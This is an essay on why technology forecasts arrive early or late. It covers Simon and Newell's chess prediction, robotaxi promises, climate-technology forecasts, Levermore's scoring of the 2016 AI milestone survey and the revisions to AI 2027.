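Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that critics would admire music written by a computer, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. IBM's Deep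 Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, twenty-nine and a half years after the chess deadline.

The chess forecast was about what anyone would achieve. Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell based it partly on how fast the field was moving. They mentioned a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several programmed with the rudiments of chess. Over the next forty years many groups wrote chess programs and computers became vastly faster, but the predicted result still came three decades late.

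The threshold formula, *w* = *d* × log₂(*K*), shows roughly how Simon and Newell could have gone wrong. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, a ten-year wait allows five doublings, or 32 times the computing power of 1957. The actual wait of 39.5 years allows almost twenty doublings, or about 900,000 times. They could have predicted the growth of computing perfectly and still been wrong by thirty years if they greatly underestimated how much computing power chess needed.

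That calculation assumes that computing power alone set the date, which Simon denied. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* recounts that Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by four games to two in February 1996. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata noted that the machine was only twice as fast by the rematch. It examined four or five possibilities at each turn, so doubling its speed let it look ahead only about half a turn further (log₄ 2 = 0.5). They gave most of the credit to better chess knowledge, such as a large library of openings and the ability to value a bishop differently in different positions. Simon had a reason to favor this explanation, since he and Newell had counted on knowledge in 1957, but the arithmetic supports him for the year before the rematch.

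Programmers had to supply much of that knowledge by hand. A member of the Deep Blue team later told Scientific American that nobody at the time clearly saw a benefit in large data sets, and that computers probably couldn't have processed them anyway. Having many rival groups also helped less than it might have, because until the 1970s most of them tried the same method, making programs consider only sensible moves, and it didn't work well enough.

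### Whether Simon and Newell were planners

One reply is that Simon and Newell were forecasting their own research. They had written a chess program with a colleague at RAND, and a recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page traces the prediction to that program. The writer, who had read the articles about the program, laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". On this view, the ten-year forecast was a project schedule, and the planning fallacy explains why it was too short.

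This explains reasonably well why Simon and Newell chose 1967, but not why everyone else missed the date too. In the example with ten independent teams, the first success came well before each team's planned date, although most of the teams ran late. If rivals and cheaper computers usually make up for an optimistic schedule in this way, somebody should have built a champion chess program by 1967, or at least by 1977. The error was also unusually large. The thesis students took 64% longer than they expected, while chess took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell forecast.

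The reply also creates a problem for defenders of the argument, because nearly all expert forecasters of AI work in AI. If that made Simon and Newell planners, it makes most of the others planners too, and the finding that people finish their own tasks late would then apply to many forecasts of capabilities. A defender who counts researchers as planners when a capability is late must also count them as planners when it is early.

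Simon never accepted that the forecast had failed. In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that computers eventually did what he had predicted. That is a fair defence of his belief that a machine could play chess at this level, but not of his ten-year timeframe.

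### Self-driving cars

It's harder to say when self-driving cars arrived than it is for computer chess, where one won match settled the question. In October 2015, one of Google's cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else inside. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. On either date, hardly anyone in the rest of the country could order such a ride.

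Companies had promised much more:

| Forecaster and date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo's public driverless service began in 2020, in one area |
| Ford, 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
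| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

The first demonstration came two years before Brin's limit, and the first public service came three years after it. All three promises were largely project schedules, so it isn't surprising that they were too optimistic. But no other company met the dates either, even though carmakers, technology companies and start-ups were spending heavily on the same goal.

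A self-driving car that completes a demonstration trip may still be too unreliable for a taxi service, which needs almost every trip to go well. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99.9% chance of getting through a ten-mile demonstration safely. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would average ten dangerous mistakes a day.

Showing that a self-driving fleet is safe also takes time. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If the self-driving cars were only as safe, the chance that they would cover *m* million miles without a death would be *e*^(−*m*/100). That chance falls to 5% at 300 million miles, which would take 1,000 cars six years at 50,000 miles a year each. Simulation and records of minor crashes can shorten the wait, but a regulator may reasonably want the miles as well. Each company has to do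 this work for its own cars, and a permit to operate in Phoenix doesn't cover Boston.

In April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but autonomous cars had provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. LEAP, an expert panel, forecast this share for 2027 and 2030. The question covered cars that meet the industry's Level 4 standard, meaning they need no human driver within the areas and conditions they are designed for.

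| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Implied yearly growth to 2027 | Implied yearly growth from 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | 3.0× | 1.4× |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% | 2.0× | 2.0× |

The general public's median forecast for 2030 was 12%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had simply assumed the share would double every year. He thought the other experts had not allowed enough for factories, investment and regulations that differ from city to city. He compared capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

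Mayland's reasoning also shows how easily a deployment forecast can go wrong. If an accident led regulators to stop all growth for one of the six years, his method would give 8.6% in 2030 instead of 17.3%. He thought growth could also be faster if regulators were relaxed and Musk turned large numbers of existing Teslas into robotaxis with a software update. Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether his forecast for the first date was closer than the median expert's.

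### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The 2022 tournament that was so surprised by Olympiad gold included forecasts about climate technology as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that these were wrong in the opposite direction:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
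| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

If air capture doubled every year from its 2024 level, it would reach the superforecasters' figure in 2029 and the experts' figure about a year later. The two-year forecasts would then have taken seven or eight years to come true.

These results covered a whole field rather than one team's project, so they are evidence against the idea that only project schedules run late. But they aren't strictly capability arrivals. Machines could already capture carbon dioxide from the air in 2022, and the question was how much they would capture. An annual total depends on how many plants are running and how well, so one unusually fast company can't make the field reach a given total much sooner by itself. Each plant is also a construction project that needs money, permits and equipment before it captures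 anything.

The domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both climate questions, but they had been more accurate on AI. In both fields, the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to make forecasts about AI more accurate in those years. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, and the climate experts and AI experts were different people.

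Energy forecasters sometimes expect too little progress, as Meng and colleagues' comparison of cost forecasts showed. But someone who had learned from that record to expect faster progress would have done even worse on hydrogen in 2024.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

A few famous cases can make either kind of error look typical, so it helps to score a whole list of forecasts. The 2016 survey of AI researchers included 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In February 2023, Levermore checked which of these tasks machines could do. He judged that the researchers' probabilities implied about nine successes by then, and he counted ten.

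He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Levermore then tested whether the researchers would have done better with later or earlier dates:

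| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait shorter by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait shorter by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Shifting all the researchers' dates earlier or later made their score worse. If they had leaned strongly in one direction, shifting the dates the other way should have improved it.

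Eight tasks had a median date within the five and a half years that Levermore allowed, and machines had managed four of them. The other four were three kinds of video game and folding laundry. Machines had also managed six tasks with a median wait of ten years, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Comparing the six early arrivals with the four late ones would be misleading, because tasks with a ten-year median couldn't yet be late in 2023. Still, the rulings fit Levermore's contrast between fast progress in text and coding and slow progress in games and robotics.

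Many of the rulings are debatable. Readers persuaded Levermore to reverse two of them in the comments on another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*. He stopped counting StarCraft as solved because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but did not reliably beat the very best. He also accepted that machines could explain their moves in a game after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him. The two changes raised the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

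Other disagreements were about what the question meant. Levermore ruled that machines could transcribe speech as well as a typical person, while one reader had been comparing them with the best professionals. He ruled that they couldn't yet translate as well as a bilingual person, partly because three bilingual friends thought they translated better than the software. His no on the high-school essay was another close call. He calculated that a yes would raise the researchers' score to 0.24, which would still be better than the 0.29 for waits either 1.5 times longer or 1.5 times shorter.

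The survey had asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly done, so his results make AI progress look slower than it would under the survey's definition. A capability can also be late simply because laboratories have little interest in it. The researchers had given a 90% chance that a machine could beat people at Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore thought this hadn't happened mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried.

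One reader suspected that the researchers' accuracy was luck. In the 2022 survey, they had predicted that machines were about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that machines could already do. Levermore agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad, although some had moved sensibly. If similar experts can be about right in one survey and predict dates that are much too late in the next, their accuracy in 2016 is only modest evidence about their other forecasts.

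### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by the end of 2025 the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. An update in July 2026 raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

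At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario fits into one year take about eighteen months. The lag varied across predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging all fifteen predictions separately gives 75% instead of 65%, but the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because seven of them concerned computing power, which its staff considered less informative about capabilities.

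Several AI Futures Project staff also overestimated AI progress in their forecasts for the survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. According to the project, three of them ranked 10th, 16th and 41st on a leaderboard of 413. They did worst relative to other participants on benchmarks that improved more slowly than they had expected.

Staff at the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again.

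The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. By that measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

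Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before they revised their forecasts, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The February grading and the November revision used different measures, so they don't contradict each other. Benchmark scores and company valuations can lag behind a scenario while research inside one company runs ahead of it. The November revision changed forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so it isn't an example of early arrival. But within two years the team had produced a scenario that was too fast and then a model that was too slow. Moving every forecast later would have improved the scenario but made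 the model less accurate.

### Conditions that separate early from late cases

Capabilities seem more likely to arrive early when five conditions hold. Each attempt takes few resources, so many people can try. The attempts are independent, so they don't all fail together. Inputs such as computing power grow quickly. People can switch methods without losing much. A single demonstration is enough, without thousands of working copies.

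One simple rule is that a case should be early if it clearly meets at least three of the five conditions, and late otherwise. The table applies this rule to ten cases.

| Case, and the forecast it is compared with | Cheap attempts | Independent attempts | Fast-growing inputs | Free to change method | Demonstration enough | Arrival | Fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 (Rivest, 1977) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early | Yes |
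| LCS35 puzzle (Rivest, 1999) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Early | Yes |
| Superhuman Go (Coulom, 2014) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes (LEAP, 2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early | Yes |
| Human genome (1990 plan) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Early | No |
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late | No |
| Angry Birds (2016 survey) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late | No |
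| Robotaxis on a large scale (Musk, 2019) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Late | Yes |
| Cheap green hydrogen (2022 tournament) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Late | Yes |
| Direct air capture (2022 tournament) | No | Partly | No | No | No | Late | Yes |

Seven of the ten cases fit, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the entries are rough judgements made with the outcomes already known, and the ten cases aren't a random sample. A fair test would be to fill in the first five columns for capabilities that haven't arrived yet.

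The three exceptions have different causes. In the genome project, sequencing became much cheaper than the planners had assumed, and this outweighed the conditions the project didn't meet. Nobody made a serious attempt at Angry Birds, so it made no difference how easy an attempt would have been.

Chess is the most awkward exception because it has the same entries as RSA-129. Rivest assumed a slow method and greatly overestimated the time RSA-129 would take, while Simon and Newell thought chess was much easier than it was. None of the five conditions covers how hard the forecaster thinks the problem is.
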